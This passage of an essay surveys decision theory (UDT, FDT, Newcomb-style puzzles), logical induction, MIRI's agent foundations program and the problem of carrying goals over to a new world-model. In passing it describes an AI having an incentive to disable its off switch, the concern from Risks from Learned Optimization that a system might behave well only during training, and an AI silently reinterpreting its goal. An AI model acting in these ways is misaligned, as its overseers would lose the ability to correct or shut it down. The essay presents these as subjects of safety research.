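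An example from Christiano, quoted by DiGiovanni, shows that double counting can also arise in mathematics. An AI is 50% confident in a mathematical statement, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time says it is true. Christiano thinks the AI should clearly bet at 99%. Now suppose a hundred copies of the AI each use such a calculator, and 99 get the right answer. If the statement is true, 99 copies see "true", and if it is false, only one does. An AI that updates on what it sees, follows EDT and cares about total winnings will multiply its odds of 99 to 1 by 99, because 99 copies would win the bet if the statement is true and only one would lose if it is false. It will therefore bet at 9,801 to 1, or about 99.99%.

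UDT avoids this by never updating, but an agent that never updates on logic has to decide how much logic to ignore. In the pi problem, paying is the better policy if the probability of an even digit is above 1/101. Suppose you check the digit with one of these calculators before the predictor arrives, and it shows "odd". The policy of paying is then worth 0.01 × $10,000 − 0.99 × $100 = $1. If a second, independent calculator also shows "odd", the policy is worth about −$99. So you should pay if you judge the policy from any time before the second calculation, but not from afterwards.

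An agent can't ignore all logic, because it needs arithmetic to see that $4,950 is more than nothing. If it ignored nearly all logic, it might have to pay a predictor who would have rewarded it if seven were even. It is also hard to say which logical facts an AI should ignore if it learned thousands of digits of pi in training. There may never have been a time when it could choose a policy but knew no mathematics.

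In the comments on DiGiovanni's essay, Dai raised a similar difficulty that applies to people. You might resolve today to adopt your current prior if you ever conclude that updatelessness is right. On reaching that conclusion, you could instead adopt the prior you had at fifteen, arguing that you would have made the same resolution then if you had known about the idea. DiGiovanni replied that only a hypothetical earlier self would see a mistake that needs correcting.

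### Dai's seven puzzles

UDT initially seemed to offer one solution to Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, cooperation between identical agents and anthropic reasoning. By the time Dai (2023) wrote *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he wasn't sure that it was even on the right track. He listed seven problems that he had hoped to solve before he moved on to metaphilosophy:

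1. Selfish values are unstable, because an agent that has them will want to change them. UDT leaves them out, but humans seem to have them.
2. Agents can gain by committing themselves before they think about what others will do, which could start a race to commit first. It isn't clear how to make an agent ignore the right logical facts.
3. UDT treats different approaches to anthropic reasoning as different preferences. This may be wrong, and if it is right, someone has to explain where those preferences should come from.
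4. A few followers of CDT can do better than everyone else in a population that mostly follows UDT.
5. Game theory is more confusing for agents that follow UDT than for those that follow CDT.
6. UDT assumes that an agent knows its own source code, and humans don't know theirs.
7. Nobody has settled how to define what would follow if an agent's program gave a different output.

The fourth puzzle is the most awkward for anyone who thinks UDT is simply an improvement. Suppose two followers of UDT and one of CDT play a game in random pairs, without knowing which theory their opponent follows. If both players cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The UDT followers expect to choose alike, and each has an even chance of meeting the other. Each would therefore average 1.5 points by cooperating and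 1 by defecting, so they cooperate. The CDT follower defects and gets 5, but would get only 3 if it switched to UDT.

One reader replied that the game simply favours the smaller of two groups whose members care only about their own group. Dai answered that the situation isn't symmetrical, because a single UDT follower among CDT followers has no such advantage.

Kosoy thought all seven puzzles could be reduced to two unfinished parts of her theory of learning agents. Her agents first demand the best result they could get, then lower their demands until some group of them can guarantee what its members demand. In a three-player version of the puzzle, identical agents all cooperate, but if one lowers its demands more slowly, it can end up defecting while the other two cooperate. A follower of CDT could therefore adopt some version of her theory without losing anything. While explaining this,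 Kosoy found that some of her earlier claims were wrong, including one that such agents always reach an outcome where no one can do better without someone else doing worse. Dai still considered most of the problems wide open.

Later work has answered parts of the list. Cooper and colleagues use a mathematical function to describe how one agent's choices vary with another's. This doesn't require source code, which helps with the sixth puzzle, but someone still has to find the right function. *Imperfect-Recall Games*, by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, extends the analysis of forgetful players to games with several players, which is relevant to the fifth. For the second, a commenter described joint work on using MIRI's logical induction to ignore logical facts, but had already run into several of the other puzzles. People were still arguing in 2026 about how EDT and updating fit together.

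### Is there a common core?

These connections may exist because the three subjects are parts of a single problem, such as how an agent should reason about a world that includes the agent. That would be encouraging for Dai's strategy, because work on the general problem might solve several particular ones at once.

But some of the connections arise only because expected utility multiplies probabilities by values, so a change in one can always offset a change in the other. All four of Beauty's highest prices equal *k*/(*k* + 1), where *k* is her odds on tails multiplied by the number of tickets she counts. The halfer who follows EDT gets 1 × 2 and the thirder who follows CDT gets 2 × 1, so *k* is 2 for both and they pay the same price. Similarly, someone who pays a lot for fire insurance may think a fire is likely or may just dread losing the house, but this doesn't show that fire statistics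 and the value of a home have a common philosophical core.

This explanation works less well for the digit of pi. UDT needs a prior over logical facts because it can treat an agent as a program whose choices follow from its code. That assumption is natural for an AI, but many philosophers who use CDT don't make it. They treat a choice as coming from outside the system they are modelling, so they don't have to ask what would follow from a mathematical impossibility.

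The connections could also reflect who chose the problems. Dai moved from one to the next, and Conitzer and Oesterheld wrote much of the formal work on how they fit together. But economists found part of the pattern independently. In 1997, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a driver who must take the second exit from a motorway to get home. The exits look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Suppose the first exit is worth 0 to him, the second is worth 4 and driving past both is worth 1. If he can't leave the choice to chance, his best plan is to drive past both, because if he planned to exit, he would always leave at the first. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks there is an even chance that it is the second, so exiting seems to be worth 2.

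Piccione and Rubinstein's point, as Battigalli (1997) summarises it, is that the best plan at the start may not remain the best even though the person's preferences never change. Tewolde and colleagues note that Piccione and Rubinstein also defined the rules of belief now called generalised thirding and double halving. They did this three years before Elga's paper on Sleeping Beauty, which is good evidence that the connections aren't just a product of Dai's circle. However, economists use expected utility too, so the connections they found may come only from using it.

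If the common core extends to philosophy as a whole, moral and metaphysical problems should be connected in the same way. Some are, but often in only one direction. In Armstrong's results, the price Beauty should pay for her ticket depends on whether she cares about total or average welfare, so a moral answer changes an answer about self-location. But proving that her credence should be one third wouldn't help anyone decide whether two happy copies are better than one. Dai himself worries that turning anthropic puzzles into ethical ones may make them harder, since people don't have a great record of solving ethical problems. Other moral questions seem unconnected. For example, switching from CDT to EDT wouldn't help hospital staff decide whether to count lives or years of life.

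Metaphysics also affects self-location. DiGiovanni points out that how you should update depends partly on what "I" means. If you are necessarily a particular person, you were bound to find yourself in that person's place, but if "I" means a first-person perspective, you might have been any of the observers. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) argues that anthropic reasoning rests on hidden metaphysical assumptions and applies to any set of things from which one might be selected, whether or not they are observers. If this is right, self-location is largely a sampling problem, and it connects to decision theory only when someone offers a bet.

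Progress on logical uncertainty would be stronger evidence for a common core if it changed people's minds about a question that doesn't involve a bet, such as whether a simulated person is conscious. None of the work on UDT or forgetful players has done this yet.

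## What MIRI's agent foundations program achieved and left unsolved

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent about ten years on decision theory, logical uncertainty and related problems, work it called agent foundations. Few groups have worked through a list of such problems for so long, so MIRI's record is probably the closest thing to a test of the problem-by-problem strategy.

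### The agenda

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, listed six topics. Four are about designing a reliable agent:

- realistic world-models, or how an agent should learn about a world that contains it
- decision theory
- logical uncertainty
- Vingean reflection, or how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself (the novelist Vernor Vinge stressed how hard it is to predict anyone smarter than you).

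The other two topics are how to build an agent that lets people correct its mistakes, and how the agent could learn what people value. Soares and Fallenstein chose topics where they thought people could make progress immediately, few others were working, and the results would help with safety in particular. They also wanted topics that people couldn't safely leave to an AI.

Soares and Fallenstein didn't expect to turn the results straight into software, and explained why with an analogy to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step a calculating machine takes follows necessarily from the last, and a chess player's moves don't. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a perfect player, which searches the tree of all possible continuations and works backwards from the ends. No computer can search the whole tree, but anyone who knows the idea can say what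 a practical program's shortcuts are approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of foundation for intelligence in general.

This analogy assumes that general intelligence has an ideal version to find, as chess does. Soares and Fallenstein were confident of some progress but less sure that anyone could fully solve the problems. They also thought that a theory of logical uncertainty was probably necessary for progress on world-models and decision theory, a prediction we can now partly check.

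### Logical induction

In 2014, according to the agenda, it wasn't clear what properties a good way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements should have, or which properties were possible. Two years later, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed an answer based on a stock market:

1. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence on a finite list. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%.
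2. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. By day *n*, for example, it might have found every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.
3. Traders are programs that look at the prices so far and decide what to buy and sell. They have to be efficient, meaning that the time they take on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
4. To value a trader's holdings, we consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that the proofs so far allow. The trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never pass some fixed amount.

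A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices. This is a weaker version of the Dutch book test, which is too strict because a bookmaker who knows one theorem you don't can take your money.

Many properties follow from this one condition, and the proofs mostly describe a trader who would get rich if the property failed. For example, if a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60 forever, so every price must eventually settle.

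Suppose the theorem prover has shown that two statements can't both be true, but their prices settle at 30 and 40 cents while the price of "one or the other is true" settles at 80. A trader can sell a share in the combined statement and buy one in each of the others. The payouts cancel, so the trader makes a profit of 10 cents and can repeat the trade every day. In the long run, then, the prices have to satisfy the laws of probability.

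The price of a statement that nobody can disprove also can't fall to zero. If it did, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5 and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total, but would collect an unlimited number of shares that might still be worth $1 each.

The condition also explains why one in ten is a sensible probability that a distant digit of pi is a 7. If no efficient program can predict such digits, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" has to approach 10 cents, because otherwise a trader could profit by betting on one digit after another.

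In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that researchers had wanted from a reasoner that isn't logically omniscient, some since the 1950s. They designed logical inductors only to be computable and hard to exploit, and the other ten properties followed.

They also proved that a program can meet the condition. Each day it combines the traders into one firm, giving each a limited budget, and searches for prices at which the firm would make almost nothing. This is hard because sentences can refer to the market, such as "this sentence is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents". Traders should buy this sentence below 50 cents and sell it from 50 cents upwards. If they could switch abruptly, no price would work. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require every trader's orders to change smoothly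 with the price, so that there is a price at which the trader neither buys nor sells.

#### Why nobody runs it

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It is very slow, and it has no way to select which questions are worth thinking about. Its guarantees also apply only in the long run, so if you replaced the first million days of prices with nonsense, the result would still be a logical inductor.

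Nobody can calculate how long to wait for good prices, either. Suppose a program could work out, for any theorem, a day after which the theorem's price would stay above 90 cents, another for 99 cents, and so on. You could then test any statement by searching for a proof while checking whether its price met each deadline. You would eventually find a proof if there was one, and otherwise the price would settle below $1 and eventually miss a deadline. This would be a mechanical test for provability, which is impossible for the reasons Turing gave.

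Logical induction still does well on the conditions that expectation and computability met. It has many consequences that its inventors didn't build in, and people can use it whatever their views on decision theory. It also settled whether one reasoner could have all twelve properties. But a mathematician can't use it to work out how confident to be today in the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers.

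### Programs that reason about each other

MIRI's work on trusting a smarter successor ran into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Löb showed that a formal system can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true" only if it can also prove P.

Löb's theorem creates a problem for an AI building a successor that reasons in the same way. Ideally, the AI would show that whatever the successor proves is true before letting it act on its proofs. By the theorem, it can show this only for statements it can already prove. It could trust a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Löbian obstacle and describe some partial solutions. Logical inductors offer another, because they learn to trust their own future probabilities, though this is different from trusting a smarter agent to act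 well.

The same theorem turned out to be useful in decision theory. In 2014 work that the agenda cites, Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied programs that can read each other's code before playing a one-off prisoner's dilemma. One program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

Two copies of this program cooperate with each other, rather than each waiting forever for the other to commit first. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. The copies can prove this conditional themselves, so by Löb's theorem they can prove that they both cooperate, and they do. Against an opponent that always defects, the program finds no such proof and defects too.

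The two programs don't have to be identical or even written in the same programming language, which matters because one of the agenda's open questions was what counts as a copy.

World-models had a similar difficulty with self-reference. An agent that considers every possible program as an explanation of the world is usually too complex to be one of those programs, so it can't consider that its neighbour might be an agent like itself. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano got around this with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle. A program could ask about itself and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, so the oracle can answer at random in borderline cases.

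Logical induction handles the sentence about its own price in much the same way. In both cases, allowing the answer to be a probability removes the contradiction, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that a consistent answer exists. Because some of the same people worked on both, the similarity is good evidence that a lesson from one problem carried over to the other, although both problems were mathematical and involved self-reference.

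### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presented MIRI's approach to choice as a rival to causal and evidential decision theory. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best results. Like its close relative, updateless decision theory, FDT takes into account predictors and copies that run the same function.

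Two more thought experiments help separate the theories. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. In the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver finds you dying in the desert. She is good at reading faces and will take you to town only if she expects you to pay her $1,000 when you get there. Once you are in town, you gain nothing by paying.

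| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Don't smoke | Smoke |
| Hitchhiker, once in town | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares think FDT is right in all three cases. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and later published his complaints in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He writes that defenders of EDT have argued convincingly that a case like the smoking lesion would have to be very unusual for EDT to give the wrong advice.

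#### Advice that looks insane

In one of Schwarz's cases, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz finds this insane because you are already facing blackmail and can't choose not to be.

How insane it is to refuse depends on how reliably the blackmailer predicts you. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1 million. A policy of refusing loses you the million whenever the blackmailer wrongly expects you to pay, while a policy of paying loses you $1 nearly every time. Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer makes fewer than about one mistake in a million. Schwarz stipulates an extremely reliable blackmailer, but with an ordinary one you would pay under FDT.

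In his other case, which doesn't depend on such odds, you are deciding whether to have a child, knowing that it would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you might never have existed, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT tells you to have the child, and you end up worse off than a follower of CDT who doesn't have one.

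One reader replied that Schwarz's cases are impossible if the predictions are perfect, since someone who refuses blackmail would never receive the threat. If the predictions are imperfect, the reader argued, followers of FDT still do better on average. Schwarz answered that he meant imperfect predictions, and he accepted that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. But he preferred to compare theories by how well their followers do in each situation, however they got into it, though he admitted that he couldn't prove this was the right test.

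Another reply was that, when you face the blackmailer, you might only be a hypothetical version of yourself in somebody's prediction. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real. That seems reasonable for a person but less so for a program, which somebody may be simulating.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, made a similar objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, you have to take one of two boxes. The left one visibly contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times has left a note saying that she put the bomb in the left box because she expected you to take the right one. Under FDT, you should take the left box. This makes sense as a policy, because it saves $100 almost every time in exchange for a minute risk of death. But once you can see the bomb, taking the left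 box means burning to death to save $100.

#### Choosing acts or building agents

Some of this disagreement comes from people asking different questions. Academic decision theorists mostly want to know what makes an act rational, while AI researchers want to know what kind of agent to build. MacAskill suspected that FDT's supporters were mostly answering the second question, in which case it was odd to present FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT. A follower of CDT can agree that building an AI that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem is a bad idea, since building one that takes only one box causes better results. Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT and cares about other people, which would cooperate with its twin but still take both boxes.

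MIRI's defenders say that the two questions are one, because the same reasoning is right or wrong whether it happens in a brain or a computer. They can also point out that a CDT agent free to rewrite itself would stop following CDT, at least in problems where the prediction is made after the rewrite.

Whichever side is right, FDT has the same gap as UDT, because applying it requires knowing what would follow if the function gave an output it doesn't give. Schwarz points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT recommends taking one box, then from the supposition that it recommends taking two, you can derive that the opaque box is empty, that it holds a million dollars, and that it contains a round square.

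He also asks whether supposing that FDT gives different advice in this problem means supposing that it gives different advice in others. If so, FDT might recommend an act here because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this question is open, and the 2014 agenda had already listed it under the name "logical counterfactuals".

Logical induction gives reasonable probabilities to statements that nobody has proved or disproved yet, but it doesn't fill the gap. Once the theorem prover has shown that a program takes one box, the probability of "it takes two" approaches zero, and logical induction gives no useful estimate of what would have happened if the program had taken two. A theory of logical uncertainty may still be necessary for decision theory, but the prediction that it would help hasn't come true so far.

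Schwarz had recommended that the journal accept a resubmission after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. He thought it made a significant point, though not clearly or accurately enough, and he complained that it ignored similar proposals by the philosophers Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. The resemblance to Gauthier's proposal is mild evidence for FDT, because Gauthier reached a similar idea from a different starting point, his work on the foundations of morality in the 1980s. A related paper by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.

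### Embedded Agency and the scorecard

In 2018 MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant restated the program's open problems in an illustrated series called *Embedded Agency*, which compares two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. He knows which buttons he can press, can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself as part of it. Emmy lives inside her world and has none of these advantages.

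Each difference leads to a set of problems. Emmy has no clear boundary between her choices and everything else, which makes it hard to say what would happen if she chose differently. She is smaller than her world, so she can't have a complete model of it. She can change herself or build a successor, so she needs some way to trust the result. She is also made of parts, and a part that pursues its own goal might work against her.

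Demski and Garrabrant present these as views of one problem, which is how to understand an agent that is part of its world. If they are right, decision theory and logical uncertainty have a common core. But the series mostly describes what researchers were confused about, so it shows that the problems fit in one framework, but not that one solution would cover them.

Work on letting people correct an AI also produced a partial result. An AI that expects 10 points if it keeps working and 4 if someone switches it off has a reason to disable the switch. Stuart Armstrong proposed giving it 6 extra points when someone uses the switch, so that it expects 10 points either way. But then it also has no reason to keep the switch working.

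| Problem | What researchers proved | What they only restated | What is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | A program can set prices that no efficient trader exploits | Degrees of belief as prices | A version that gives good answers in a reasonable time |
| Decision theory | Programs can cooperate by proving things about each other | A choice as the output of a function | What would follow from a different output |
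| World-models | With an imaginary oracle, agents can model others like themselves | The agent as part of its world | What such an agent should believe at the start |
| Trusting a successor | Logical inductors trust their own later probabilities | Trust as a problem about proofs | Trusting a smarter agent's actions |
| Accepting correction | An AI can be indifferent to its off switch | Correction as a problem about incentives | Making it want the switch to work |
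| Goals in a new ontology | No general result | Finding the goal's objects in a new model | How to do this |
| Learning human values | No general result | Learning from examples and asking about unclear ones | Which unclear cases matter |

The problem in the first row has the clearest success and most resembles ordinary mathematics. The agenda also mentioned moral uncertainty, but Soares and Fallenstein labelled it a philosophical problem and largely left it aside. MIRI's record therefore provides little evidence about how the strategy would do on questions about whose suffering matters.

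### What outsiders thought

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, asked outside academics and its own advisers to review some of MIRI's papers. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that MIRI's agenda was less promising than other safety research it might fund. It compared MIRI's output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly to support a group that had worked on AI risk before most others.

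The following year it awarded $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning researcher whom its advisers respected had reviewed logical induction very positively. The two verdicts show how much one result can affect the assessment of a small program.

Some academic philosophers have complained that nobody has written up FDT or its relatives precisely enough to tell whether they compete with CDT and EDT. The complaint seems fair, since parts of these theories are still undefined, but it doesn't apply to logical induction, which has a formal definition and proofs.

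### How the program ended

MIRI began to divide its research time before it published logical induction. In July 2016, it announced in *New paper: “Alignment for advanced machine learning systems”* that it would spend about half of that time on a new machine learning agenda. MIRI hoped that ideas that worked on one of the agenda's problems would also help with others.

In a 2018 update, Soares described further lines of research that MIRI had started the year before and would mostly keep private. He called their general aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. In its 2020 update, MIRI reported that these newer projects had largely failed and that it was looking for other approaches. Agent foundations, a separate line of work, continued.

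In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its leaders thought that research on aligning AI was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and that governments needed to stop or slow AI development. Later that year, MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team.

So MIRI ended the program mainly because it expected to run out of time, and its failure to finish is weak evidence against working on one problem at a time. Suppose such a small team had only a one in ten chance of finishing in a decade even if the method works. If you started out 50% confident that the method works, MIRI's failure to finish should lower that only to about 47%.

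MIRI produced logical induction within two years of publishing its agenda, which is fast for a problem that dates back at least to 1950. But the question of what would follow if an agent chose differently was open in 2014 and still is, even though several capable people worked on it and solved a related problem.

The approach Garrabrant and colleagues took may also be useful elsewhere. They note that it wasn't clear what would count as a solution, and that researchers in this position often list the properties a good answer should have, then look for patterns and conflicts among them. Kenneth Arrow did something similar for voting in 1951, when he listed a few reasonable requirements for combining people's rankings and proved that no method could meet them all. This approach can produce an answer or show that there isn't one, but only when people can agree on the list and state it precisely.

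### Results used elsewhere

Logical induction was a theory of belief and didn't cover choice. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, partly fills this gap. In their theory, competing hypotheses recommend options to an agent and predict the reward for taking them. Hypotheses that repeatedly overestimate the reward lose influence. The agent can learn to choose well even when an option's value depends on a calculation it can't do, such as finding a distant digit of pi.

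Reflective oracles helped with a problem in game theory. Economists wanted players who learn about each other to start with a set of hypotheses that includes the truth, but a player that can consider many possible opponents tends to be too complicated for those opponents to consider. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that players with access to a reflective oracle can avoid this problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds on the same idea in its theory of agents that predict themselves along with the rest of the world.

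The program's most widely used idea was an informal concern that one part of an agent might pursue its own goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, including Garrabrant, took up this concern and asked whether machine learning could produce a system with goals of its own that behaves well only during training. Researchers at AI companies have since run experiments on this with language models.

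Others continue to work on the original questions outside MIRI. In 2025, Kosoy and Alexander Appel published bounds on how well an agent can learn to act when its model of the world is only partly right, as it is for any agent smaller than its world. The same year, John Wentworth and David Lorell proved conditions under which two agents with different models of the same data must have some concepts that translate into each other.

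## Carrying values over to a new picture of the world

In MIRI's work on agent foundations, nobody found a general way to rescue an agent's goal once the agent stops believing in the things the goal is about. People could face the same difficulty. Suppose a woman wants above all to stay alive, and a machine can record her body in perfect detail, destroy it and build two exact copies in different cities. Until now, having the same body, having the same memories and being the only person with those memories have always gone together, but the machine separates them. She could know every physical fact about the machine and still not know whether using it would mean dying, surviving or surviving twice.

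Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) describes a robot in a similar position. It collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains coins, sofas, people and pets, and its goal is a function that takes such objects as inputs. When a prankster replaces the model with modern particle physics, the function receives particles, which it can't process, and the robot crashes. To keep working, the robot would have to identify the coins in the new model, a task AI researchers call ontology identification.

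Crashing is at least fairly safe. The wiki entry *Ontological Crisis* warns that an AI could instead reinterpret its goal in a way nobody detects until something goes wrong.

Dai thinks people's values depend on a picture much like the robot's. We treat ourselves, other people and inanimate matter as basic kinds of thing, and we treat pain as if it were a label attached to a person. When we learn physics, we keep this everyday picture and use physics only to improve its predictions, rather than restating our values in terms of particles. One commenter said that knowing apples consist of atoms had never made it hard to eat them. Dai calls keeping the everyday picture rather clever, but he doubts it would still work if people had huge numbers of copies or merged into group minds.

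### A map between two models

The term "ontological crisis" comes from Peter de Blanc, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms.

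One option is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about the world outside the agent. For example, an agent whose only goal is a higher thermometer reading might heat the thermometer instead of the room.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the model changes state, possibly at random, and gives a sensor reading that depends on the state it reaches. De Blanc looks for a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's states, and a map ψ in the other direction. Either map can be probabilistic, so a state in the new model might count as 70% one old state and 30% another.

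A good pair of maps lets each model stand in for the other:

1. Take a state in the new model and translate it into the old model with φ.
2. Use the old model to predict what an action will do.
3. Translate the prediction back with ψ, and compare it with what the new model predicts directly.

The agent also does this in the opposite direction, and checks that matching states give similar sensor readings. Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the tables of probabilities for moving between states after action *x* in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be the tables for sensor readings. De Blanc's description then amounts to choosing φ and ψ to minimise

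Σ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

with the sum running over all actions *x*. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero when they are the same. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it maps to.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It thinks the corridor has four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. Then it discovers the corridor has five. De Blanc's program found the map below. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the third cell from the left.

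| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the answer is what most people would expect. But no map can be perfect, because the corridors have different lengths. For example, stepping right from new cell 2 leads to new cell 3, but an agent that predicts this step through the old model gives cell 3 only a 28% chance and cell 4 about 72%.

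The other goal shows how much the answer depends on choices unrelated to what the agent values. In the old corridor, the third cell from the left was also the second from the right. In the new one, these are different cells, and the map gives full value to the second from the right, apparently because it is one step from an end the agent can see. If the builders had chosen the third cell because it was two steps from a door on the left, this would be the wrong answer. The scoring rule is also arbitrary in counting every action separately, so a second button that moves the agent right would give rightward moves more weight and could change the map. De Blanc's program found several solutions that no small change would improve, and he reported the best of ten runs. An agent that stopped after one run could end up with a different goal.

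A deeper problem arises when values depend on differences that don't show up in behaviour. Suppose the old model distinguishes a person who feels pain from an imitation that behaves identically, and the agent cares only about the person. The new model also has two states that behave identically, but describes them in terms of particles. De Blanc's rule gives both ways of matching the old states to the new ones a perfect score of zero. The agent would therefore care about whichever new state its search happened to match to the person, although a philosopher would say that the correct match was the only question that mattered.

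De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. A commenter on Dai's essay suggested doing without a translation. Some process in people's heads turns the physical world into their everyday picture of it, and another turns that picture into a value judgment, so the two together already assign values to physical worlds. This works in familiar surroundings, but it would also value a convincing hologram of a happy child as much as a real one.

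### Two features that always agree

Today's AI systems mostly learn what to aim for from examples, so they have no written goal function that could fail when their picture of the world changes. They still have to extend what they learned to a new picture of the world. De Blanc anticipated this when he suggested assigning utilities to only some states of a single model and having the agent generalise to the rest.

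Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, give this ability its name, which means taking a concept defined in a narrow context and extending it safely to a wider one. Two of them, Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong, worked on it at Aligned AI, a company in Oxford. (Armstrong is also the author of anthropic decision theory.)

Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* uses photographs of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled training images, every smiling face has the word HAPPY and all the others have SAD. A system that learns to sort these images perfectly might have learned to recognise expressions or to read. The labels fit both, so they can't show which one the system's builders wanted, and the benchmark requires the system to learn both.

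To do this, the system also gets unlabelled images, and in some of them the word and the expression conflict. The proportion that conflict is the "mix rate". Lee and colleagues had already published a method for this kind of task, DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. It trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled data but classify the unlabelled data differently, then uses a little extra information, such as a few labels, to choose among them.

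DivDis encourages disagreement by penalising classifiers whose answers carry information about each other. This is harmless at a mix rate of 50%, where the word on an image is unrelated to the expression. At 10%, the two correct classifiers agree on nine images out of ten. If happy and sad are equally common, their answers share about 0.53 bits of information, out of a possible 1 bit. The penalty therefore pushes DivDis away from the correct pair.

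Aligned AI reported that its own method scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 over mix rates from 0% to 30%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a system can score 0.75 just by reading the word and giving the same answer for the expression. It would get every word right and half the expressions.

A commenter objected that this is a clustering problem. You could sort the unlabelled images into four groups, see which two also appear in the labelled data, and pair the other two groups with them in both possible ways. That gives two classifiers without any notion of a goal. He didn't expect his procedure to win, but it makes the task look more like statistics than working out what someone meant. Aligned AI answered that the benchmark was a toy model of something engineers could use to catch unexpected changes in deployed systems.

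The company also tested its approach on CoinRun, a platform game. In training, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so an agent can earn the reward by learning either to get the coin or to go right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a standard agent for 200 million steps, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place.

Their own system, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), first explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any rewards. It compared those levels with its training data and produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to going right and getting the coin. A person then looked at two images, each showing a situation that one candidate rated highly, and picked the image that showed success. ACE trained on the new levels for 100,000 steps, using the corresponding function as its reward. A cautious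 version had no human help and used the average of the two candidates as its reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves and jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Cautious ACE | 65.42% |
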